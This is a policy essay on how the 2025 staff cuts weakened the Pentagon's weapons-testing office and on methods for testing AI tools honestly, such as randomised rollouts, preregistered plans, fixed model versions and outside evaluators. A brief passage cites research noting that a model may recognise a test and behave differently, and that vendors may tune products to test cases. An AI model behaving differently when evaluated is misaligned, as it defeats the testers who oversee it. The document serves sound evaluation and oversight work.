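The American system already divides the work roughly this way, since the services' testers run the tests and DOT&E reviews them. But DOT&E needs enough people to do its own analysis. Between 1990 and 1997 its authorised staff for operational testing fell from 48 to 41 while the number of systems it oversaw rose from 186 to 219, and some staff told GAO that they could not attend all their program meetings. With too few people, DOT&E may end up copying the services' conclusions again, as it did in the 1980s.

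## How a tester loses independence while the law stands

In 1987, GAO criticised DOT&E for relying on the services' conclusions. The office already had most of the legal powers it has now, but too few staff. Since May 2025, it has kept its powers but lost much of its ability to use them, again mainly because it has too few staff.

### From 126 posts to 30

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to give up every function the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff to 30. It could also keep 15 military staff and one senior executive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). The office had relied on 100 to 200 contractors, and it had to end all contractor support by 3 June.

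Reports differ on the office's size before the order. The magazine counted about 94 staff in total, which would make the cut about half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's later count of 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Cutting 126 posts to 30 removes about three quarters of them.

The figures differ partly because the first comparison includes military staff and the second does not. But a total of 94 people cannot include 106 civilians, so the two counts must also use different dates or definitions. GAO used DOT&E's own staffing data, so 126 is probably the better starting point.

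GAO also listed the authorised civilian posts by unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The posts for May 2025 add up to only 89. Military Times (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates. Neither appears in the table, so they probably held the other 37 posts. One of them had dealt with policy and emerging technologies. The number of posts had recovered to 45 by September 2025, so DOT&E added none over the next four months.

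In January 2026, the four units for air, naval, space and land warfare had 28 posts to oversee 173 programs. That is about six programs per post, compared with about four before the cuts. Six is high, but the figure was already about five in 1997, when some staff could not keep up. Today's staff also have far fewer contractors to help them.

An average also doesn't show who oversees which programs. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Suppose an expert on ships takes over the assessment of a device for jamming enemy radar. The expert can attend the test and read the service's report, but may not notice that the device was tested against a radar the enemy stopped using years ago. The expert will find it hard to do more than repeat the service's conclusions, which is what DOT&E's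 staff did in the 1980s.

The action officers said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in a larger office, but they know the workload best. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault.

DOT&E lost seniority as well as people. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials, and were roughly level with a two-star general. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the deputies' duties to action officers, who do them on top of their existing jobs and supervise nobody. An action officer who objects to a general's test plan now has less support from above. The current director told GAO of plans to make the deputies supervisors again, though at a lower rank. The House's defence bill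 for 2027 has a section on the deputy directors, according to BillSponsor.

The office had only an acting director, Carroll Quade, during the cuts. He came from the Navy, where he oversaw testing policy and advised the service's head of acquisition, according to ExecutiveGov. An acting director who may return to one of the services has a reason not to antagonise it, although this does not show that Quade softened any report.

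### A shorter list of programs

DOT&E's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, reports that the list fell from 251 to 152 after the staff cuts. DOT&E publishes new lists at irregular intervals, so the two counts may come from different versions of the list.

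GAO found that some programs were removed because they had finished testing, others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because DOT&E had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Removing a cancelled program does not weaken oversight. DOT&E's decisions that oversight was unnecessary are harder to interpret, because the office had just lost most of its staff and may have had nobody available to do the work.

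The Army's new rifle, the XM7, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a removal from oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the August 2025 list kept the rifle and its ammunition under oversight for live-fire testing but not for operational testing. Live-fire testing examines what weapons do to their targets and how well equipment survives attack. DOT&E may have thought the important operational tests were over. But the M16 rifle's jamming in Vietnam after inadequate testing was one of the scandals that led Congress to create the office.

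In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the staff cuts had contributed to the shorter list, and whether the services or the defense industry had helped choose which programs to remove (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They requested answers by 26 August. If the services did help, the organisations under test would have had a say in which programs the tester no longer covered.

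### A faster route with fewer tests

A program can also stay off the list by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a purchasing procedure that lets the services build prototypes and field equipment quickly without many of the usual steps. Such programs fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate unless the Director chooses to add them. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 of these programs were on the list, even though Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them.

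If DOT&E picked its 15 programs at random from the 110, a manager with a troubled program would have an 86% chance of avoiding its oversight (95 / 110). The real chance should be lower, because DOT&E presumably concentrates on the riskiest programs. But to find those, it has to know a good deal about all 110, which is difficult for an office with 28 posts in its four main units.

Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. They did not have to show that anyone had done so, and a service can have good reasons to hurry. The two motives are difficult to tell apart because a manager who wants to avoid a test will fill in the same paperwork as one who wants to help troops sooner. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

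This gap probably matters more for AI than for ships or tanks. A battlefield AI system can go from prototype to regular use quickly, and its developers can argue that a slower procedure would leave troops with an outdated model.

### The right to see data that nobody can open

The law entitles the Director to every department record the office needs. But the department's raw test data was in a repository run by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre under contract to DOT&E. When Hegseth ended contractor support, work on that contract stopped, and DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

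This was made worse because some action officers were taking over programs from colleagues who had lost their jobs. Someone new to a program needs the old test results more than someone who has followed it for five years does. Nobody had refused DOT&E access or changed its legal rights, so there was no decision for the Director to appeal.

DOT&E also lost some of the secure rooms where staff may read classified material. Without a secure room, an action officer can make little use of the legal right to see a classified test report. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository and whether DOT&E needs more secure workspace.

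A civilian ministry could easily have the same problem with an AI tool. If the vendor stores the records of what users asked and how the tool answered, an evaluator may lose them when the contract ends or changes, even if the ministry's rules grant full access.

### What the waiver board can waive

The AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory rules on testing, contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive DOT&E's approval of test plans for major weapons, or the requirement to wait for DOT&E's report before full production, because Congress put both into law.

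This limit protects the testing of missiles much better than that of office software, because most of the rules that would require testing a chatbot for administrative staff are probably policies, which the board can waive.

It is unclear which testing rules the board has waived, if any. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, credit the Pentagon with clearing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal". They think this was necessary, but that the department has not built the staff, policies and infrastructure to evaluate what it deploys. Removing an obsolete security form and removing a user trial would both count as clearing a barrier, so the value of the board's work depends on which barriers it removes.

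Some of those decisions should eventually become visible, because the law requires DOT&E's annual report to assess each fiscal year's waivers of testing requirements and any concerns they raise, according to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk. The board began work in fiscal year 2026, and the report for that year is due by 31 January 2027. But DOT&E may not hear about waivers for AI tools that it doesn't oversee.

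Waiving rules has not kept the AI strategy on schedule. Initial demonstrations of the flagship projects were due in July 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. This suggests that testing rules were not the only obstacle, though the projects might have been even later under the old rules.

A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026 added to the pressure for speed. It requires new models to be deployed within a month and calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also makes assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry found that the memorandum names no office to do this work and directs no money to it. Nobody in particular is responsible if the checks don't happen, while an official who misses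 the deployment deadline will have to explain why.

### Reviewers who work for the head of adoption

In 2022 the Pentagon gave an office the task of overseeing the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026. Leaving seven posts empty weakens an oversight office as much as dismissing seven people would, but it attracts less attention because a post can stay vacant for years without anyone signing an order.

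The CDAO took over the department's responsible-AI work in 2022. If the responsible-AI office is still part of the CDAO, its reviewers answer to the same official who has to report each month on how fast AI is spreading. A reviewer who delays a flagship project also delays that official's results, even if the official wants safe systems. The law that makes DOT&E independent of purchasing officials does not cover the responsible-AI office.

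Civilian agencies have a similar arrangement under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects how it will perform in real use. The agency must also write an impact assessment, which includes an independent review, and monitor the system once it is in use.

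The independent review takes place inside the agency. That can work well if the reviewer has a separate budget and superior, but a reviewer from a neighboring office may depend on the same leader who announced the tool. An outside reviewer would have fewer such ties but would know less about the agency's work.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system by determining in writing that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The same officer is responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, and so will probably be quicker than a tester to call an impediment unacceptable, much as a program manager tends to see faults as things to fix later.

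The memorandum offers some protection against this, because the chief AI officer must track waivers, report them to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. An official who knows that outsiders will read the reasons for a waiver has to give better ones. These requirements make the civilian procedure more open than that of a board that waives rules without publishing its decisions, though the Office of Management and Budget wants faster adoption too.

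Limited pilots can be exempt from the requirements if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. It is sensible to relax the rules for a small trial, since the agency is trying to find out whether the tool works. But the exemption becomes a problem if the agency keeps extending the pilot. A tool that starts with 50 volunteers and later serves 5,000 people should have to pass the required tests at some point, and the official who decides when also promotes adoption.

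Many office tools are outside the strict rules. A chatbot that drafts internal emails doesn't decide anyone's benefits, so the agency can give it to staff without running the tests those rules require. This is reasonable on safety grounds, but it means the rules do little to establish whether the most widely used tools save any time.

### Reports behind an access card

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E took down its website's links to 25 years of annual reports. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported at the end of August that readers needed a Defense Department access card to see the collection. The office's own director, Amy Henninger, gave the order, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*.

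The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. This is a reasonable worry about future reports. One report may mention that a radar overheats and another that its spare parts arrive late, and an AI system could connect the two facts across thousands of pages.

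That reason is much weaker for hiding old reports, which anyone could have downloaded for years. On 17 August, POGO found that many of them still opened for anyone who knew their web addresses, and it published its own archive of them. The removal therefore inconvenienced voters and journalists more than it hindered a foreign intelligence service.

Of the two laws that apply, the one that governs DOT&E requires an unclassified annual report for Congress that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Congress added that wording in 2022, after DOT&E angered critics by producing a controlled version of its report containing information the public could not see. The office can comply by sending the report to Congress, even if the public cannot read it.

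A separate law in the U.S. Code, *Public availability of Department of Defense reports required by law*, requires the secretary to post reports to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable". When Congress was considering this rule, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote that it would exempt classified and proprietary information and anything exempt from freedom-of-information requests. POGO argues that removing the reports appears to break the law. The Pentagon might reply that posting them is no longer practicable because AI can now analyse them, but it would have to explain why that applies to every report since 2000.

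The Pentagon has restricted the reports before. After the September 2001 attacks, it kept the annual report off its public website, but reporters and the public could still get printed copies, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Thomas Christie, a former director of the office, wanted the reports back online and pointed out that the law already allowed a separate classified version for anything sensitive.

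Congress still receives the reports, so the people who decide on funding can learn of a bad result. But DOT&E has no veto, and much of its influence comes from publicity. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press covers the annual report and Congress then pays attention. Legislators have less reason to object to a faulty aircraft if voters can't see the report that describes it.

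Readers cannot simply turn to other sources. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon also blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter in July 2026 because it said the report contained controlled information. An official would not tell the magazine whether future DOT&E reports would be public. The report due in January 2027 will be the first test of the new policy.

### Two new duties from Congress

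After the staff cuts, Congress amended the law on DOT&E in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. One amendment gives the Director a new duty to ensure that operational testing "supports" the objectives of the defense acquisition system.

The new duty's effect depends on which objectives the Pentagon emphasises. If the aim is to buy weapons that work, a test that exposes a faulty one serves that aim. But Hegseth said in November 2025 that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle". A service that objects to a six-month test can now argue that the Director has a legal duty to support faster purchasing. The Director can reply that the law still makes the office independent of purchasing officials, so both sides can probably cite the law.

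Congress had earlier rejected a blunter version of the idea, a draft provision for fiscal year 2015 that would have required DOT&E to ensure that its work did not "unnecessarily impede" schedules or increase costs. That rule would have been harder for the Director to comply with, because almost any extra test takes time and money, and somebody can always call it unnecessary.

The other amendment helps DOT&E by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Congress also authorised the Director to hire federally funded research centres, such as IDA, and told the secretary to make sure there was money to do so. These provisions respond fairly directly to the cuts of May 2025.

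The secretary who ordered the cuts also makes the budget request and decides what counts as enough. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two thirds for fiscal year 2027. Congress can give the office more than the Pentagon requests, but it cannot easily make the Pentagon fill posts with experienced testers, who may have found other work by the time the money arrives.

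DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a conciliatory tone. In the introduction he signed, Quade promises to support Hegseth's overhaul of purchasing and says DOT&E has maintained its objectivity and independence. The report is dated March, but the law required it by 31 January.

DOT&E plans to use data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use by troops, and to separate them much less. This could be an improvement, since the National Research Council's panel wanted testers to collect information throughout development. But the Sergeant York's supporters once presented developmental results as operational ones. DOT&E also has fewer people who can check how contractors produced their data, though it will need more of them if it accepts more of that data.

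### The Pentagon's case for the cuts

The Pentagon argues that DOT&E had taken on work the law never gave it, that the services already do their own testing, and that a smaller office would save money and get weapons to troops sooner. Some people who value the office partly agree. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called it useful but burdensome. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense". Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's former chief scientist, strongly opposed the cuts but acknowledged that the office performed many "unstated functions", such as promoting new testing technologies.

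Duplication is the weakest of these arguments. The services run their own tests, but DOT&E has sometimes reached different conclusions than they did, so its work is not redundant. Officials also told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that DOT&E was unique in auditing equipment across all the services.

The Pentagon could be right that some programs will move faster. Hegseth has said he wants to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning he would accept more purchases that go wrong if troops get useful weapons sooner. This position is coherent, and in a war it might well be correct. But GAO's earlier studies found that oversight rarely caused large delays, so cutting it may not save much time.

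Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Suppose a serious fault costs $800 million more to repair if nobody finds it until after full production. The cuts would then lose money if they let through more than one extra fault of this size every 2.7 years (800 / 300). Nobody knows whether they will let through that many. The saving is also only about one dollar in every 5,000 of the proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget for 2027.

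The Pentagon has published little evidence for any of this. Hegseth cited a "comprehensive internal review", but in August 2026 Warren and Norcross were still asking for any studies behind the cuts and for the source of the $300 million estimate. They wrote that the department had offered no justification as of May. Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, due within 60 days of an appropriations act for 2026. The office had not submitted it by May.

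Zacharias and another former official suggested that the Pentagon made the cuts because it wanted to field new systems such as Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense shield, without tests that might embarrass it. The Pentagon told CNN that the cuts had nothing to do with Golden Dome. The critics have shown that there is a motive, but not that anyone acted on it.

It will be hard to learn from experience who was right. Suppose 20 weapons have serious faults, and a fully staffed DOT&E would find 16 of them while the smaller office finds eight. The annual report will then list half as many faulty weapons as before, and an official could cite the drop as proof that weapons have improved. Zacharias made the same point: "No testers, no failures." The missed faults may turn up years later, in combat or in repair bills, when it will be hard to tell whether a larger office would have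 caught them.

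## How to test AI honestly while adoption continues

An institution can test an AI tool honestly without an office like DOT&E and without delaying adoption. A large rollout usually takes months anyway, because staff need training and somebody has to connect the tool to the right databases. Managers who choose which teams start first will probably pick the ones most likely to succeed, but if they draw lots instead, the teams still waiting become a fair comparison group.

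### Letting chance decide who goes first

In a randomised rollout, everyone gets the tool, but chance decides who gets it first. The sponsor keeps its promise to the whole institution, and the comparison group only has to wait. MedTech Corp nearly ran such an experiment by accident when its branches halved the query quota at different times. If headquarters had chosen the order at random, the rise in sales would have been much stronger evidence that the higher quota was reducing them.

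Suppose an agency has 40 teams, gives the tool to 20 of them in January and to the other 20 in July, and compares their output in June. Team output has a standard deviation of 10% of the average, so about two thirds of teams are within 10% of it. The two halves would differ a little even if the tool did nothing. The smallest true effect that the agency can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 2.80 × 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 8.9 points,

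where σ is the standard deviation and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of teams in each half. The 1.96 is the usual significance threshold, and adding 0.84 gives a true effect of this size an 80% chance of clearing it.

Few office tools are likely to raise a whole team's output by nine points. If this tool raises it by four, the agency has only about a one-in-four chance of getting a statistically significant result. Without one, a sceptic could truthfully report "no significant effect" even though the tool is useful.

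The agency can detect smaller effects if it records each team's output before the rollout. Much of the difference between teams is permanent, because some have more staff or easier cases. If earlier output has a correlation of 0.8 with later output, it accounts for 64% of the variance (0.8²). Adjusting for it reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 6 (10 × √(1 − 0.8²)), and the smallest detectable effect falls to about 5.3 points. The adjustment costs the agency almost nothing if it starts recording output before January. Even with the adjustment, the agency would need about 280 teams to detect an effect of two points.

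The calculation assumes that the tool affects only the teams that have it. If the tool raises their output by ten points, but waiting teams gain three because colleagues run drafts through it for them, the agency will measure a gain of only seven. Spillovers can also make the tool look better than it is. If both groups draw cases from one queue and the teams with AI take the simple ones, the other teams will look slow because they are left with the hard cases.

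Randomising whole offices prevents most of this, but teams in the same office tend to resemble each other, so each extra team adds less information. With four teams per office and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the smallest detectable effect grows by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 1.4. Without adjusting for earlier output, the smallest detectable effect would be about 12 points.

The American nudge units' record suggests that governments can run randomised trials routinely, though letters and emails are easier to assign at random than a tool that changes how people work together. An impatient sponsor can also easily ruin the design. If a minister orders the July teams to start in March, the comparison ends before people have learned to use the tool. An agency can make an early start less tempting by buying the second batch of licences with a July start date.

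### When nobody works without AI

After July, every team at the agency has the tool, and the agency may find, as METR did, that people are no longer willing to work without AI. It can still compare two tools, two versions of one tool, or two ways of using a tool. For example, it could randomly assign half the claims teams to check every AI draft and the other half to check only the large claims. But if one option slows staff by 5% and the other by 10%, the first will look better even though both do harm.

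An agency can also randomise encouragement. Everyone may use the tool, but a random half of the teams get an invitation to a practice session on, say, using it to draft decision letters. Suppose 70% of staff in the invited teams then use it for letters, against 40% in the others, and the invited teams' output is 1.5 points higher. The invitation changed the behaviour of only 30% of people, so the estimated effect on them is

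1.5 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 5 points.

This corrects for keen people using the tool more, because the invitations were assigned at random. It works only if the session affects output solely through use of the tool. If the trainer also explains how to write a clearer letter, the estimate of the tool's effect will include the effect of that advice. The estimate also applies only to people who use the tool because they were invited, not to those who would use it anyway or never would.

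Dividing by 0.30 enlarges the error as well as the effect. With 40 teams and the adjustment for earlier output, the smallest detectable effect would be about 18 points (5.3 / 0.30), so the method suits institutions with hundreds of teams. The method is also useless under a quota that everyone meets, because an invitation then cannot change how much people use the tool.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

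Even when the comparison is fair, a manager can choose a more flattering outcome metric after seeing the results. An institution can prevent this by writing down the main outcome metric, the threshold for failure and the stopping rule before the pilot starts.

Suppose the 40-team agency calculates that its tool must raise output by 3% to pay for itself. With the adjustment for earlier output, its estimate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way. It could agree in advance to decide as follows:

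| Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4.3 to 11.7 | Keep the tool |
| 4 points | 0.3 to 7.7 | Continue the comparison for three months |
| −2 points | −5.7 to 1.7 | Drop the tool |

An unprepared agency will argue over the middle row, and under a mandate it will usually end up keeping the tool. The plan should therefore also specify what happens if the result is still unclear after three more months. Either dropping or keeping the tool can be reasonable, depending on its price and how hard it would be to bring back.

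A stopping rule limits the false results that come from checking a pilot repeatedly. Suppose managers check the results of a useless tool at five points and end the pilot the first time they see a statistically significant difference. The chance of a false result in either direction rises from 5% to about 14%. If they stop early only for good results, the chance of a false success is about half that. The agency can avoid this increase by fixing a single date for the analysis or by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. It can still stop the pilot at once if the tool does serious harm.

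A program manager can write a plan with a threshold so low that no tool could fail, so someone else should approve the threshold. A written plan can also be too rigid to account for unexpected benefits. For example, a tool that doesn't help with case files may turn out to be excellent at translation. Evaluators should report this as an unplanned finding and test it in the next pilot, since it may be due to chance.

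### Registers and promises to publish

A written plan is little help if the manager can withhold both the plan and the result. If every pilot is listed in a register before it starts, leaders can see which results are missing. They can also count how many AI pilots were started, a total that nobody has at present.

Medicine provides the best-known evidence that such commitments change results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. In 2000 the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare their main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later.

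The drop is far too large to be chance, but this is a before-and-after comparison, like Governor Ribicoff's comparison of traffic deaths. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but nobody can tell from these figures how much.

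The evidence from cancer research is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new oncology drugs, found that registered trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones did. This held after allowing for sample size, industry sponsorship and whether patients knew which treatment they had. It may be because companies were quicker to register the trials they expected to succeed. Institutions could easily do the same with a voluntary register of AI pilots.

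Many researchers also did not register their trials. *Registration of published randomized trials* combines 19 studies and estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. An institution can do better because it controls the money. Its finance department could refuse to pay for any pilot that lacks a register entry, and refuse to renew the licence until the result is recorded there too. This would not cover free trials or tools that staff pay for themselves.

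A promise to publish goes further than a register. Some journals offer "registered reports", in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods before anyone collects data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. According to *Preregistration in practice*, Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary psychology papers.

Some of that gap may come from what researchers choose to study, since they may prefer registered reports for testing ideas they doubt or checking other people's findings. But these studies don't seem to be duller or worse. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 similar ordinary papers and rated the registered reports more rigorous and no less novel.

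Filing a plan without a guarantee of publication seems to have less effect. Two other comparisons, which mixed registered reports with studies that had only filed a plan, found smaller gaps in the share of positive results (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). *Preregistration in practice* compared studies with and without filed plans and found no significant difference. We would expect this if part of the problem is that researchers don't write up null results, because a filed plan alone gives them no reason to.

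A ministry could copy the stronger version by having its audit committee approve each pilot's plan and set a publication date at the same meeting. The analyst then has to write up even a dull result, because the committee is expecting it. The evidence for that version comes from academics, who get a publication whatever they find. A ministry analyst gains much less, so the committee would need to follow up on late reports.

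### Who tests and who decides

A register records that a result is due, but a tester still has to report it when it is unwelcome. Testers risk less by doing so if their appraisals, promotions and budget come from the audit or finance department rather than from the sponsor. The best evidence for this is the record of DOT&E, whose support made it easier for the services' own testers to take unpopular positions. Nobody seems to have measured whether testers of office AI report more failures when their careers don't depend on the sponsor.

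The testing budget also needs protection, and it is easiest to reserve before the rollout. Suppose a ministry buys 20,000 licences at 250 each, for 5 million a year. If it set aside 1% for testing, roughly the share that DOT&E estimated for weapons, the 50,000 might pay one analyst for part of a year. Testing an office tool therefore probably requires a larger share of the budget than testing a fighter jet. Even a reserved budget is at risk, because the leader who reserved it can withdraw it, as happened at DOT&E.

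The person who launched a project should not decide whether to continue it. Californian banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left, but a sponsor can hand the decision to a colleague before the pilot begins, without anyone having to leave. The colleague will not have to admit a mistake, though two directors who judge each other's projects may learn to be lenient with each other. Someone from outside the sponsor's circle avoids this problem but may know little about the work.

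Rewards are harder to get right. The manager who finished a bad system did so because stopping would have cost a promotion worth 120,000, while wasting 4 million of the ministry's money felt like losing only 40,000. If the ministry guarantees managers a comparable post after they end a project, and this reduces the career loss to 30,000, this manager will stop. But if the ministry also pays a bonus of 60,000 for each project ended, a manager can gain by cancelling a good one. Cancelling a project worth 2 million more than its remaining cost would feel like losing only 20,000, so even after the 30,000 career loss, the manager would come out 10,000 ahead.

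Removing the penalty for ending a failing project is therefore safer than paying a bounty for ending one. An institution could give the same credit for a well-documented negative result as for a positive one. The evidence that this works is limited and comes mainly from experiments with hypothetical projects, such as the one by Tan, Smith and colleagues.

### Testing a tool that keeps changing

These arrangements rely on the tool staying the same throughout a pilot. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, a tool could go through several versions during a six-month trial. The simplest response is to keep the same version for the whole trial. The contract has to allow for this because vendors withdraw old models.

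A trial needs to control more than the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) relays a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, that a better "harness", the software combined with a model to make an agent that can carry out tasks, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testers should therefore also hold constant the standing instructions, the connected databases and the harness, or at least record when each changes.

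Testing a fixed version of an AI tool gives clear results, but the vendor may have replaced that version by the time they arrive. Some findings will still apply to the new model. If clerks approve wrong drafts because they have three minutes per case, a better model will produce fewer wrong drafts but will not give the clerks more time. Findings about staff training and checking are therefore more useful than a precise accuracy figure, and the pilot report should present the two separately.

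The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023) called for testing to continue throughout a system's life instead of ending when troops receive it. GAO drew a similar lesson from leading companies, which release a first version with just enough functions to be useful, then repeatedly test and refine it with its users. In 2025, GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's test policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for the two procedures that account for most weapons spending. GAO studied makers of physical products that run on software, so its findings are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

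A repeat test of an office tool can be quick. Suppose an agency keeps 400 old cases with answers that experts have checked, and runs every new version on them. The old version gets 360 right and the new one gets 368. The new version fixed 20 of the old one's mistakes but made 12 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, these 32 cases would split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √32, or about 5.7. The actual difference is 8, or 1.4 standard errors, so the new version may be no better. The agency should read the 12 new mistakes before switching, since they may all concern the same type of claim.

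This is a developmental test, which does not measure how clerks use the answers. The agency can run one on the day a new version arrives, and run an operational test with real staff twice a year or after a large change. The plan should define what counts as a large change. The agency should keep the test cases secret and replace some regularly, because a vendor may otherwise tune the product to them.

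Test cases also have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing only a finished model. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An agency cannot examine those procedures and controls by running old cases.

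Monitoring the tool in use avoids both problems because the cases and procedures are real. Suppose an expert checks 100 randomly chosen outputs a week, and the tool normally makes a serious error in 2% of them. Over four weeks, the expert should find about eight serious errors. If the agency investigates when the four-week count reaches 13, it has about an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled and about a 6% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed.

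Four weeks is about as long as a model might last under the 30-day rule, so the alarm could go off just as the vendor replaces the version that caused it. The agency can avoid this by checking 400 outputs in the first week of each new version and fewer later. This is expensive, and the expert must also check the outputs without knowing which version produced them. But it finds errors that clerks missed, which a survey of users cannot do.

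### Letting outsiders in

An institution that doubts its own testers' independence can bring in outside testers. AI developers have recently begun to do this, and have had to agree in writing on what the outsiders may see and publish. A ministry would face many of the same questions, although the developers' evaluators mostly study whether models are dangerous rather than whether they save clerks time.

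In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A Japanese article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), gives the terms in more detail. Six METR staff got company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, the internal design of its models. It encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

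Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. In the two higher tiers, evaluators can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, but they may say whether they think a removal was justified. Anthropic still has the final say on what falls into a category, so it is important that METR, which is in the top tier, has the right to tell readers what it could and could not see.

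Evaluators can sometimes criticize a company even under weaker terms. METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under an earlier agreement that let the company veto publication or delete anything. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic deleted nothing, although the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough. It doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

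Redaction mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

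A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee whose job is scrutiny. A ministry could settle this before a test starts by naming an audit office or legislative committee that will receive the complete report.

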